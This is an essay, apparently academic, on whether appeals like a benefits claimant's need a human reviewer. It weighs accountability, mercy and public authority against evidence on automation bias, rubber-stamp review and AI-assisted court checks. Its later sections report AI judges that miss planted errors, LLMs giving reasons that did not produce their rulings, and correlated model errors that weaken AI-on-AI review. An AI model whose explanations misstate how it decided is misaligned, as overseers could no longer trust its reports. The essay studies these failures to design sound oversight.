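1. When a court enforces a ruling, the state uses force against the loser, so somebody must be able to answer for the ruling.
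2. To answer for a ruling, a person must have made it their own judgment, and must be able to take criticism and act differently next time.
3. An AI system cannot do this, and it is a legal fiction to say that its developer does it instead.
4. Courts should therefore enforce a ruling only if a person has adopted it as their own.

Judges answer for their rulings, but they are mostly immune from claims for damages, as Phillips found when he sued his judge. Arbitrators do not always have to explain their decisions, since the parties can agree to an award without reasons. Meliniotis thinks that a name and a signature still mark the ruling as somebody's judgment.

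If the person who signs the decision need not give reasons and cannot be sued, it isn't obvious what the loser gains from having a person sign it. A defender could say that it gives Ana somebody to blame. If a tribunal member carelessly decides that she is a liar, she has reason to resent it and the member has reason to feel ashamed, while resenting a program makes little more sense than resenting the weather. Making the program more accurate would not remove that difference. But many people would gladly give up having someone to resent in return for a lower risk of wrongly losing their appeal.

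Meliniotis's argument bears on appeals more than on first decisions, although he does not put it that way. He reports that in England's online service for money claims, an algorithm sets the instalments when a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay, and anyone unhappy with them can ask a judge to reconsider. He would also let courts enforce a settlement that two parties sign after seeing an AI system's answer, because they have adopted it themselves, but he objects to a promise to obey a ruling that nobody has seen yet. It seems to follow that a machine could decide first, as long as a person decides before the state compels anyone who objects. A failure to appeal is harder to interpret, because many people who do not appeal have not accepted the result.

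Meliniotis also insists that the person at the end of the process must actually decide the case. In his view, a judge who lets AI summarise the case, pick out the issues and draft the reasons becomes an editor or a "mere publisher" of the ruling. By that standard, Nevada's referees and the AAA's arbitrators can answer for their rulings only if they work through the file themselves.

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi 2024) raises a related objection. It argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would reach them through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and that a valid judicial decision has to rest on a different kind of rationale. Huq replies to the general worry about unreasoned decisions that people supply the reasons earlier, when they choose the data and the goal. That reply suits a system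 like Robodebt, where an official chose averaging and could have tried to defend it. It suits an LLM much less well, since nobody decided in advance how it should weigh a text message against a signed form. The objection also applies to human judges who, like Shenzhen's, leave the reasons to an LLM.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue from democratic equality that people who judge others should be open to judgment in turn. A juror who remembers that she could one day be the defendant will think "there but for the grace of God". They call this *role-reversibility*, and they see it as part of what makes judgment a form of self-rule. An AI system cannot stand trial, lose its benefits or go to prison, so on their view it cannot share in self-rule as a judge, though they would accept robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants.

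Making an AI forum more accurate or independent would not answer the role-reversibility argument, but the argument fits some human tribunals badly. A senior judge with a secure job and a pension is very unlikely to need unemployment benefit. A requirement that the judge could conceivably change places with Ana does little to protect her, and many human judges would fail a requirement that they run a real risk of ending up where she is. Juries meet that stricter requirement much better. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury trial as their paradigm, though they concede that role-reversibility was not, in any strong sense, the historical reason for having juries.

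In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. It could therefore be necessary only while humans judge. One plausible end is to stop a ruling class from treating others in ways it will never be treated itself. Software belongs to no class, but the ministers and officials who commission it might, so the demand for role-reversibility would fall on them. They would meet it better if the system that hears Ana's appeal also heard their own benefit claims, and this would not require a human to review each case.

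Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that equal standing is valuable in itself, and not only as a precaution. But that argument is no longer specifically about appeals, because it also condemns the program that first refused Ana, and perhaps speed cameras too. Their later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023), does not go that far. It defends keeping "certain spheres of human judgment" even if machines become better by every measure of outcomes. Whether a reviewer must be human then depends on which decisions belong in those spheres, and the case is much easier to make for a criminal verdict than for an unemployment claim.

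### Being heard by another person

The agency has in effect told Ana that it does not believe her, and a hearing lets her answer. Huq quotes several legal scholars who thought this was the point of a hearing. Jerry Mashaw wrote that people feel a need to explain and justify their actions, and that taking away the chance denies their self-worth. T. R. S. Allan connected taking part in a procedure with the law's moral claim to the loyalty of equal citizens. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that people who ask only whether rulings are correct overlook other values, including reciprocity between judge and judged. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, treats the meeting between judge and parties as central to how lawyers understand a fair trial, and asks whether anyone can "encounter a machine in a meaningful way".

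The argument has three premises. A person whom the state treats as untruthful or undeserving is entitled to answer. Answering means giving reasons to someone who can understand them and might be moved by them. Only another person can understand and be moved in that sense. If all three are true, Ana is entitled to a human reviewer, however good the machine is.

Someone could accept the first two premises and still think a careful hearing before an AI system is enough. In the robot court experiments, a hearing before a machine made the procedure seem fairer. The third premise is harder to assess, because "understand" can mean two things. If understanding Ana means picking out what matters in her account and changing the result when she is right, a good enough machine understands her. If understanding her also requires some sense of what it is like to be fired, it is much less clear that any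 machine does.

Huq replies that American law does not protect personal participation for its own sake, since a defendant's right to a lawyer mainly protects the choice of who will speak for them. He also thinks that facing a human can be humiliating, because in a busy benefits office or criminal court a powerful stranger goes over a person's failings, ranks them quickly and may take a dislike to them. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and adds that overloaded agencies already treat people coldly and can keep them waiting for years. Huq also suspects that our children will not miss the human, and that the wish for one might be little more than "an aesthetic preference".

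Tiga Tsfayo, whom the councillors disbelieved, would probably recognise the humiliation that Huq describes. If a machine found honest claimants credible more often than tribunal members do, the state would accept the word of more of them, which is also a kind of recognition. Ana's colleague might also prefer to tell a machine that he could not pay his rent. These are good reasons to let people choose a machine, but weaker reasons to refuse a human to someone who asks for one, because the dignity at stake is hers and she may have her own view of what respects it.

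Huq admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response to Allan. If the claim is that the state's legitimacy rests on people's personal participation, Huq cannot refute it without a theory of legitimacy, which he does not offer. He says only that he does not find it compelling. The essential view goes further than Allan's claim by adding that taking part before a machine does not count. But Huq's argument, the best-known case against a right to a human decision, does not refute one of the essential view's main premises, though nobody has proved that premise either.

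This argument is more closely connected to appeals than the others are. Nobody heard Ana before the agency refused her claim, so the appeal is her first chance to answer. Under this argument, a human must listen while the result can still change, but only to people who want a human to hear them.

### Mercy and the unforeseen case

The computer scientist Reuben Binns uses the term *individual justice* for the idea that each case should be decided on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. He sees this as a reason to keep humans involved. Koulu finds a similar idea in the structure of the law, which relies on the decision-maker's discretion to keep decisions proportionate and sensible and to prevent gross miscarriages of justice. The argument is that no rule foresees every case, that justice sometimes depends on recognising why a case is different, and that software built on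 past cases cannot do this.

This is partly a claim about ability, and machines' abilities change. An LLM can read an unusual story and point out what is unusual about it. Huq adds that the law often gives a closed list of facts that count, so a fact outside the list makes no difference, whoever hears it. But "good cause" for resigning has no such list. Deciding whether two months without pay is good cause takes a value judgement, and Huq's case for machines does not extend to such judgements. In 2020 he saw no reason to think that machines could make decisions with an ethical element, then or in the foreseeable future. LLMs now answer such questions fluently, but it is still hard to say what would make their answers well calibrated.

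One can also ask whether human judges provide individual justice. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release a defendant on a promise to return to court or to require money first. For each magistrate, they looked for a decision tree that could reproduce the decisions from the answers to at most five questions about a case, such as the defendant's age or whether other charges were pending. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, they found a tree that matched at least 85 per cent of the decisions.

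That percentage leaves out the roughly 18 per cent of decisions that no good tree could explain. If a magistrate made 1,000 decisions with the average share of such cases, 180 would be excluded. A tree that got 85 per cent of the other 820 right would account for about 700, or 70 per cent of all the magistrate's decisions. The researchers read 100 of the excluded cases and attributed them to errors on forms, records from other places, and details that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. In one pair of family assaults with the same class of charge, one defendant was released without paying and the other was not, because one attack was much more violent. The researchers treat such cases as noise, which suits their purpose, but a defender of individual justice would say that judges exist to decide them.

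Other results are less favourable to the magistrates. Individual magistrates decided similar cases the same way about 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed with each other only about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Models of two of them gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of the cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger. These differences depend on which magistrate is on duty, so attention to the individual defendant cannot explain them.

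A simple decision tree may be able to predict a judge's decisions even if the judge thinks about each case, just as a doctor who sends everyone with chest pain to hospital is predictable but may still think about each patient. The decisions studied were also first decisions about bail, not appeals. Manchanda and colleagues do not argue for replacing judges, and they say that people always need recourse to a human when the data are wrong or the circumstances unusual. The study therefore supports having a human at the final stage of review at least as well as it supports having a machine make the first decision.

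Mercy is a better candidate for something only a human can give. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. An agency could program a system to shorten every tenth sentence, or the sentence of every first offender with a sick child, but it would then be running a lottery or applying a rule, not showing mercy. Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision. But people can have a right to ask for mercy. A prisoner who petitions for clemency is not entitled to it, but can fairly complain if nobody able to grant it reads the petition.

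Mercy is especially a matter for review, because people can be let off only after the rules have been applied against them. It requires one human at the final stage with the power to relent. A more accurate machine would not replace that person, because mercy means departing from the result that the rules correctly give.

Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), also expect AI to affect appeals more than most areas of law, because people value discretionary moral judgment in appeals. They predict that AI adjudication will turn legal culture away from such judgment and towards what they call "codified justice". If this is right, our children might not miss the human, as Huq predicts, but that would not show that nothing had been lost.

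### Who may use public power

A court or an agency uses power that belongs to the public, so whoever decides Ana's appeal needs the public's authority. People usually get that authority by being appointed to an office and accepting its duties, often under oath. An AI system cannot accept a duty, so on this argument its rulings are never acts of the public, however fair they are. Meliniotis comes close to this view when he says that a decision-maker must be able to occupy an office and understand that the law binds them.

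But legislatures authorise rules as well as people. Parliament did not give Ana a hearing before it denied benefit to people who resign without good cause, and Huq points out that legislation can change people's rights dramatically without entitling them to take part individually. If parliament may authorise a rule that refuses her, it can presumably authorise a program that applies the rule, as France's parliament has done. If this reply is right, the argument shows only that humans must be in charge of the system.

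The reply works less well for an LLM. Lawmakers who pass a rule know what it is. Nobody can say in advance how an LLM will interpret a text message and a signed form, so lawmakers who authorise one to decide are delegating a choice they have not made. They do the same when they create a tribunal, but its members hold an office and the LLM does not. The argument is therefore stronger against a system that could consider everything Ana had to say than against crude software like the program that refused her.

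Huq accepts that a human at the end of the process can be useful, because someone with discretion can second-guess the lawmakers and let the law develop. But he sees this as one option in designing institutions, which could put the same check elsewhere, and not as a right Ana has.

The argument applies to every official decision, not specifically to appeals. Making the machine more accurate does not weaken the argument, and making it more independent may strengthen it, because a machine that no one in power could influence would be even further from the public's control.

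### From 1,200 euros to prison

Higher stakes do not automatically support the common view that machines may decide small claims but not serious cases, because they also make mistakes worse. Suppose human reviewers get 85 of every 100 appeals right and the machine gets 95. Requiring a human would then give ten more people in every hundred the wrong result. In benefits appeals, some of them would lose 1,200 euros, while in criminal appeals, some would stay in prison for crimes they did not commit. Whatever only a human can give must therefore be worth much more in criminal appeals to make up for the greater harm.

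A human reviewer probably matters more in appeals against prison sentences than in appeals over benefits, and not only because prison is worse than losing money. An agency that refuses a benefit is applying the conditions for a payment, but a court that sends someone to prison also condemns them on behalf of the community, and condemnation, like an apology, seems to need somebody who means it.

| Argument | Ana's 1,200 euros | A prison sentence |
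|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer for the ruling | Survives as a right to a human decision at the end, if she asks | Survives whether or not the prisoner asks |
| Judge and judged could change places | Weak, since few judges will ever need the benefit | Strong, especially for juries |
| Another person must hear her | Survives if she wants it, because the agency has rejected her word | Survives |
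| Someone must be able to show mercy | Hardly applies if the tribunal has no power to waive the rules | Strong |
| The public must authorise the decider | Needs humans in charge who know how the system decides | The same |

Even the arguments that survive have to be weighed against Ana's other needs. If a human hearing takes a year and the AI system can decide tomorrow, she may not be able to wait for a human. Huq quotes the American judge Henry Friendly, who observed that at some point an extra safeguard costs substantially more than it is worth. But neither of these two arguments requires a human to hear an appeal that she would win anyway. The AI system could grant it the same day, and if it was going to uphold the refusal, she could insist that a person hear her and decide afresh.

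Criminal appeals could work similarly, so that a machine could free a prisoner but only a human could decide to keep one in prison. Huq would object that if humans review only the refusals, they will let through some people the machine had rightly refused. An agency could reasonably accept that risk when 1,200 euros is at stake, but a court might not if it meant releasing someone violent. The arrangement also doesn't help in a dispute like the one between the roofer and the contractor, because any ruling goes against one of them and the loser could always insist on a human.

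## Do human reviewers secure independence and accountability?

Someone who holds the proxy view wants a human to hear Ana's appeal because human reviewers usually have certain qualities, above all independence and accountability. Whether they do have these qualities is an empirical question. A reviewer can be independent of the parties, of whoever decided first, or of those in power, and may have one kind of independence without the others. Accountability also has several parts, since a reviewer may have to explain a decision, face a sanction for it, or lose the job over it.

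### Independent of whom?

Courts and tribunals usually exclude anyone with a stake in the result, and a party who suspects a conflict of interest can object. The board that heard Tiga Tsfayo's case was not independent, because its members came from the council that would have had to pay her. But a reviewer with no stake can still defer to one side. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk-assessment software, cites a 1975 study of bail hearings. The judges claimed to weigh many factors, such as the charges and the defendant's record and local ties, but they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. No rule on conflicts of interest would have caught this reliance on one party.

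Independence from the first decision-maker is easier to arrange, because the appeal can go to another organisation. The American news organisation ProPublica reported a case in which the first appeal stayed with the same company. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. His health insurer, Cigna, refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He then went to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. A human signed each decision, and only the one who did not work for Cigna disagreed with the company. Employment is the obvious explanation, but one case can't prove it, since the outside reviewer may simply have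 been more careful.

Secure posts and salaries let judges rule against a government without risking their jobs or pay. Having many reviewers also helps, because a minister who wants fifty tribunal members to change their approach has to pressure all of them, and any one might refuse or talk to a journalist. These protections are weaker where members serve short terms that the minister can renew, and weaker still where court leaders can follow a judge's sensitive cases on a screen, as some do in China. Even when reviewers are free to rule against the government, it may ignore their rulings, as happened with Robodebt in Australia.

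### Accountable for what?

Human judges can explain their decisions, but their explanations may not match how they decide. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, American federal courts say they weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether two trademarks would confuse consumers, but only the similarity of the marks and the closeness of the products seem to affect the result. The judges may well be sincere, but a company that spends its appeal contesting any other factor is probably wasting its money.

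Sanctions are weaker still. Judges can face discipline for misconduct, but a litigant generally cannot sue them over a bad ruling, as Phillips found in Nevada. Fear of blame can also push a reviewer towards the machine. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. In cases that could have gone either way, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 40 per cent. An earlier version of the paper suggests that judges had less to lose from a mistake because the recommendation reduced their liability. A judge who frees someone who then commits a crime can point to the software. If that is right, making reviewers more afraid of sanctions would make them agree with the machine more often.

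The wrong person can also get the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that the chief and the software's vendors bore more of the responsibility, because they chose to use the system.

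Making judges easier to remove makes them more accountable but less independent, because a government that can easily dismiss a bad judge can also easily dismiss a good one who rules against it. Most countries therefore make judges hard to remove, so human tribunals that are independent of those in power tend to be less accountable in this way. A benefits agency's own reviewers, by contrast, can be dismissed by their employer but cannot safely defy it.

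### What happens when people check a machine

Laws increasingly call for a human to check decisions made by software. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals of this kind. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them rest on the assumption that people can reliably oversee an algorithm, but Green concluded that the vast majority of research counts against it.

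Part of the reason is automation bias. People make errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the software despite contrary evidence. A reviewer in Ana's case would make an error of omission by never asking for her manager's text message, and an error of commission by reading the message and still signing a draft that says she resigned. Police officers in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it, and in some experiments an explanation made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.

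*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes than people who saw none, though overall performance stayed the same. An agency that measured only accuracy would miss a similar change in its reviewers' standard of proof.

Reviewers who do disagree with the software often make things worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges were not penalised for being lenient or strict. If a judge released 70 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again had the algorithm picked the 70 per cent.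 Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated this from differences between judges, to whom the court assigned cases more or less at random.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after a different defendant, out on bail, was arrested for a serious violent crime.

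Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less pessimistic than Green about the evidence on judges. They find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. The first randomised trial of such a tool in a court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. In another study, recommendations influenced judges less over time. Green also says that judges regularly override algorithms, so Green and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mostly disagree about whether the overrides do harm. One analysis of the randomised trial found that the algorithm would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did.

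Useful review means overriding the right cases, and the evidence suggests that a minority of judges can do this. But these studies all concern forecasts of what a defendant will do, whereas Ana's reviewer has to establish what happened in a conversation. Ana can also supply the kind of information that the best bail judges used. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that the wider research consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument.

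### Reviewing 55 pages in four minutes

The best recent test of human review in a legal setting comes from the Los Angeles Superior Court, which is also testing Learned Hand's drafting tool. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for *default judgments* in debt cases, which are rulings for the creditor when the debtor does not respond. Only 6 per cent of people sued over debts there respond. A default judgment is not an appeal, but the court's staff do similar work because they must find flaws in somebody else's paperwork, and in these cases nobody points them out.

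Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first checked how well the court does this. They studied 188 cases in which companies that buy unpaid debts had won by default. At least three trained research assistants checked each case against the law's requirements, and the majority view counted as the right answer. In 4 per cent of cases the court should have refused judgment, for instance because the debt was too old. In 10 per cent it should have awarded less, and 32 per cent contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. If the 4 per cent rate holds across all requests, the court wrongly grants around 1,200 a year.

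Court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case of about 55 pages, or just over four seconds a page. The court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have ended the case.

The team, mostly from Stanford, then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it searches the file, extracts the relevant quotes and tables, confirms they appear in the original, and only then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages. The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes with one of the court's own attorneys, and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each.

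| Requirement | Students alone: correct | AI alone: correct | Students with AI: correct | Time the AI saved students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
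| Request matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |

Without the assistant, the students made the most mistakes on dates, addresses and balances, which they had to search many pages to find. With it, they made 62 per cent fewer errors on the balance, 48 per cent fewer on the address and 47 per cent fewer on the date. Across all requirements, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. The time savings on ownership and on proof of agreement could be due to chance, as could the accuracy gains on the last four rows.

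Students with the assistant were also better at refusing bad requests, and they did not refuse more good ones. In the 11 reviews where the request should have failed outright, students working alone rejected 8 and those with the assistant rejected 9. Where the creditor had asked for too much money, the figures were 11 and 17 out of 18. These numbers are small, but students with the assistant also wrongly rejected fewer requests for the most serious kind of defect.

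Some students accepted wrong recommendations from the AI in cases that others working alone got right, but students caught most of the AI's mistakes. Even so, they added little to the AI's performance. Averaged over the seven rows, students alone scored about 88 per cent, the AI alone 93 and the two together 94, and the difference between the last two is not statistically significant. When checking the request against the original claim, students with the AI did slightly worse than the AI alone.

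Students had more than twice the time that court staff get, and a checklist, so the study probably understates how badly a hurried reviewer does without help. It lasted one session, and nobody knows whether the students would still have opened the highlighted passages after six months. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long trial at the court. They suggest that the assistant helped because people can check an answer with a citation faster than they can find the answer themselves. That answers one of Green's objections, that judging a prediction is harder than making one. But a citation shows only what the software found. If the software overlooked Ana's text message, the reviewer would have no citation to check, and no highlighted passage can settle whether she or her manager is telling the truth.

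### Real and nominal review

Van Terheyden's first refusal carried a doctor's signature because many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that software compared the diagnosis with a list of the tests Cigna accepted for it, and sent mismatches to a doctor in batches. "We literally click and submit," one said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 in two months, which at that speed is about 40 hours' work. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal.

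Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Cigna (2023) describes the program as simple software, without AI, that matches codes to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests. It says patients don't lose care because of the program, since the check comes after treatment. Whether a doctor reviewed a claim doesn't depend on whether the software counts as AI.

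Four things separate a review like this from a real one, and an outsider could check all of them.

Time is the easiest condition to measure, because an agency can compare the minutes spent on a case with the length of the file. Nobody can read a case file in 1.2 seconds. Reviewers need enough time to review a case properly, but having it helps only if they use it.

The reviewer also needs to read the record. Cigna's doctors signed refusals without opening the patient's file, according to the former employees, while the outside reviewer who overturned the refusal had read it. A tribunal member who reads only a software-written summary is somewhere between the two.

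It is harder to tell whether reviewers are free to disagree. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these claims. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reprinted by the doctors' group PNHP, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) describe a medical director who felt that pressure in other work. They report that dashboards allowed four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, and that colleagues told her they could not do the job well in that time. Much milder penalties can also have an effect. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI suggestions corrected them less often when a correction took extra effort. Some agencies require officials to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but require neither for agreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also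 asking reviewers for reasons when they agree, having them reach their own view before they see the software's output, and auditing a sample of agreements.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to change the result. The judges who reviewed the board's decision in Tsfayo's case could not decide for themselves whether she was honest. But Green points out that officials in most high-stakes settings can already override an algorithm, so having that power is little evidence that they use it well.

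Reversal rates alone cannot show whether a review is nominal. The Los Angeles court's record of granting 92 out of 92 requests looks bad only because somebody else checked the requests. An agency could continuously test for nominal review by slipping files with known errors into its reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

### A human one can name, retrain or dismiss

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and reply that human failures are still preferable because people can be held to account. ProPublica could name the doctors and publish their totals. After its report, a congressional committee and the Labor Department opened inquiries, and two Cigna members sued the company in California over the lack of what state rules call a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Reviewers can also lose their work. HealthLeaders reports that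 at least one earlier Labor Department investigation led to the removal of a doctor and the outside organisation that employed them. Angelova and colleagues think courts could teach weaker judges to use the facts that the best judges rely on, which would be a more hopeful remedy than dismissal.

The strongest part of this reply, which its defenders rarely mention, is that an organisation that needs people to sign its decisions also creates witnesses, and some of them will be uncomfortable enough to speak. The 1.2-second average came from Cigna's own documents, but former Cigna doctors and executives explained to the reporters how the system worked.

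Still, Cigna had used the system for more than a decade before the story appeared. Alan Muney, a Cigna executive, had developed it with his team, and the company's lawyers had approved it. Dismissing the doctors who signed the refusals would have changed little if their replacements received the same batches and scorecards. Public pressure reached the people who ran the company, who would have been there whether or not doctors signed the refusals. Van Terheyden won his $350 before any publicity, after a reviewer who did not work for Cigna read his file.

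## Could an AI-run forum secure them without a human?

If the law sent appeals like Ana's to an AI-run forum in which no human decided any case, a designer could try to give that forum the independence and powers of the outside reviewer who decided in van Terheyden's favour. The forum's independence and accountability would depend on who controlled it, and outsiders could check most of the relevant facts.

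### Who controls the forum

| Condition | The forum meets it if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, training, instructions and money | A body with no stake in the results controls all four, on a fixed budget | The agency writes the instructions, or the company that sold the first system also sells the reviewer |
| Difference from the system under review | Tests show that it catches that system's known mistakes | Both systems tend to fail on the same cases |
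| Power to overturn | Payment follows automatically from its ruling | The agency can treat the ruling as advice |
| Open record and reasons | Ana sees the file and the reasons, and outsiders can test the system | The supplier claims a trade secret |
| Power to suspend it | A court or parliament can, for published reasons | The agency can, or nobody can |

The instructions need the closest monitoring because they are easy to change. A minister would struggle to make fifty tribunal members believe employers' forms, but an official with access to the AI forum's instructions could add one line giving a signed form more weight than later testimony. People like Ana would then lose every time, with no tribunal member to object.

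Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that American agencies should log every change to an AI system as a safeguard. If an update materially altered who wins, which factors count or how different groups fare, the agency would have to give notice and explain it. The log has to cover updates to the model as well as changes to a rule's wording, because either can amend the rule.

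Suppliers are a further problem. Katyal quotes a warning by Brauneis and Goodman that an algorithm's opacity can enable "corporate capture of public power". Caputo proposes contracts that let the government inspect the system and switch suppliers, and public development of AI for core functions. An agency that could not switch suppliers would find it hard to suspend a faulty forum, even if the law allowed it.

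A reviewer with no stake in the result can still miss most errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, LLM judges showed no sign of favouring models from their own family, but each judge accepted 90 to 97 per cent of the incorrect steps it assessed, excluding one model's answers. A legal power to overturn decisions would do little good if the forum missed errors at that rate.

AI judges did better when they could consult an accurate record. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) put eight models in the role of a judge and planted an error in a lawyer's argument. The judges adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9 per cent, though some may have remembered the real case instead of checking the record. They were much worse at explaining what was wrong. They identified and corrected the error in only 9 per cent of rulings under ordinary instructions, and in 25 per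 cent when reminded of their obligation. If Ana won a ruling that didn't explain the error, she would get her money, but the agency would not learn what to correct.

An LLM may also give reasons that did not produce its ruling. Caputo proposes checking stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. This is easier with a machine than with a tribunal member, who cannot forget a case and hear it afresh. An auditor can rerun Ana's appeal several times without the manager's text message. If the ruling cited the message but the result never changes, the message probably did not decide the case.

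The power to suspend the forum is the hardest condition to design. If nobody can switch it off, nobody is accountable for leaving a faulty one running. If the agency can, the forum needs the agency's approval to keep operating. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, has a similar weakness. Abiri cites research showing that such a body's reliance on the company that set it up can limit its independence, its access to data and the effect of its rulings. A legislature could reduce the danger by giving a court the power to suspend the AI forum. It could also require human tribunal members to hear appeals during a suspension, so that the agency would gain little from one.

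### Mistakes that two systems share

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims, gets 1,000 of them wrong, and everyone affected appeals. A reviewer that misses 20 per cent of the mistakes leaves 200 wrong decisions, or 2 per cent of the total. One that misses 90 per cent because it has the same faults as the first system leaves 900, or 9 per cent. (Both figures assume that the reviewer never overturns a sound decision.)

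The program that refused Ana only checked for a box on a form, and an LLM that reads her text message is unlikely to repeat that mistake. The risk of correlated errors grows if the agency also replaces the program with an LLM.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different LLMs make the same mistakes. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies made them. A model that graded others overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given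 the same answer.

Newer models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the models' errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Small models that anyone can download were right about 66 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models.

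These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a second opinion helps. Suppose a leading model decides 1,000 cases with two possible outcomes and gets 80 wrong, and another system then decides them all again.

| Second system | Mistakes caught, of 80 | Sound decisions overturned, of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| Another leading model, error correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
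| Small model, error correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The other leading model misses 48 of the 80 mistakes, or 60 per cent. At the agency with 1,000 wrong decisions, that would leave 600 uncorrected. The small model catches more mistakes, but it turns so many correct decisions into wrong ones that nobody would let it make the final decision.

None of the three systems improves overall accuracy if its answer simply replaces the first one. A second opinion helps only if it brings something new, such as Ana's text message, which the first system never saw, or if the agency uses the disagreements, for instance by sending them to a human. If the errors were independent, the human would review about 147 cases, including 74 of the 80 mistakes. With two leading models, the human would review about 65 cases, and 48 mistakes would be missed because both systems agreed on them.

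At a minimum, an agency can present the refusal to the AI reviewer as someone else's work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output that they would correct in text from another source, with a blind spot rate that averaged 64.5 per cent. Evidence is mixed on whether using a model from a different supplier also helps.

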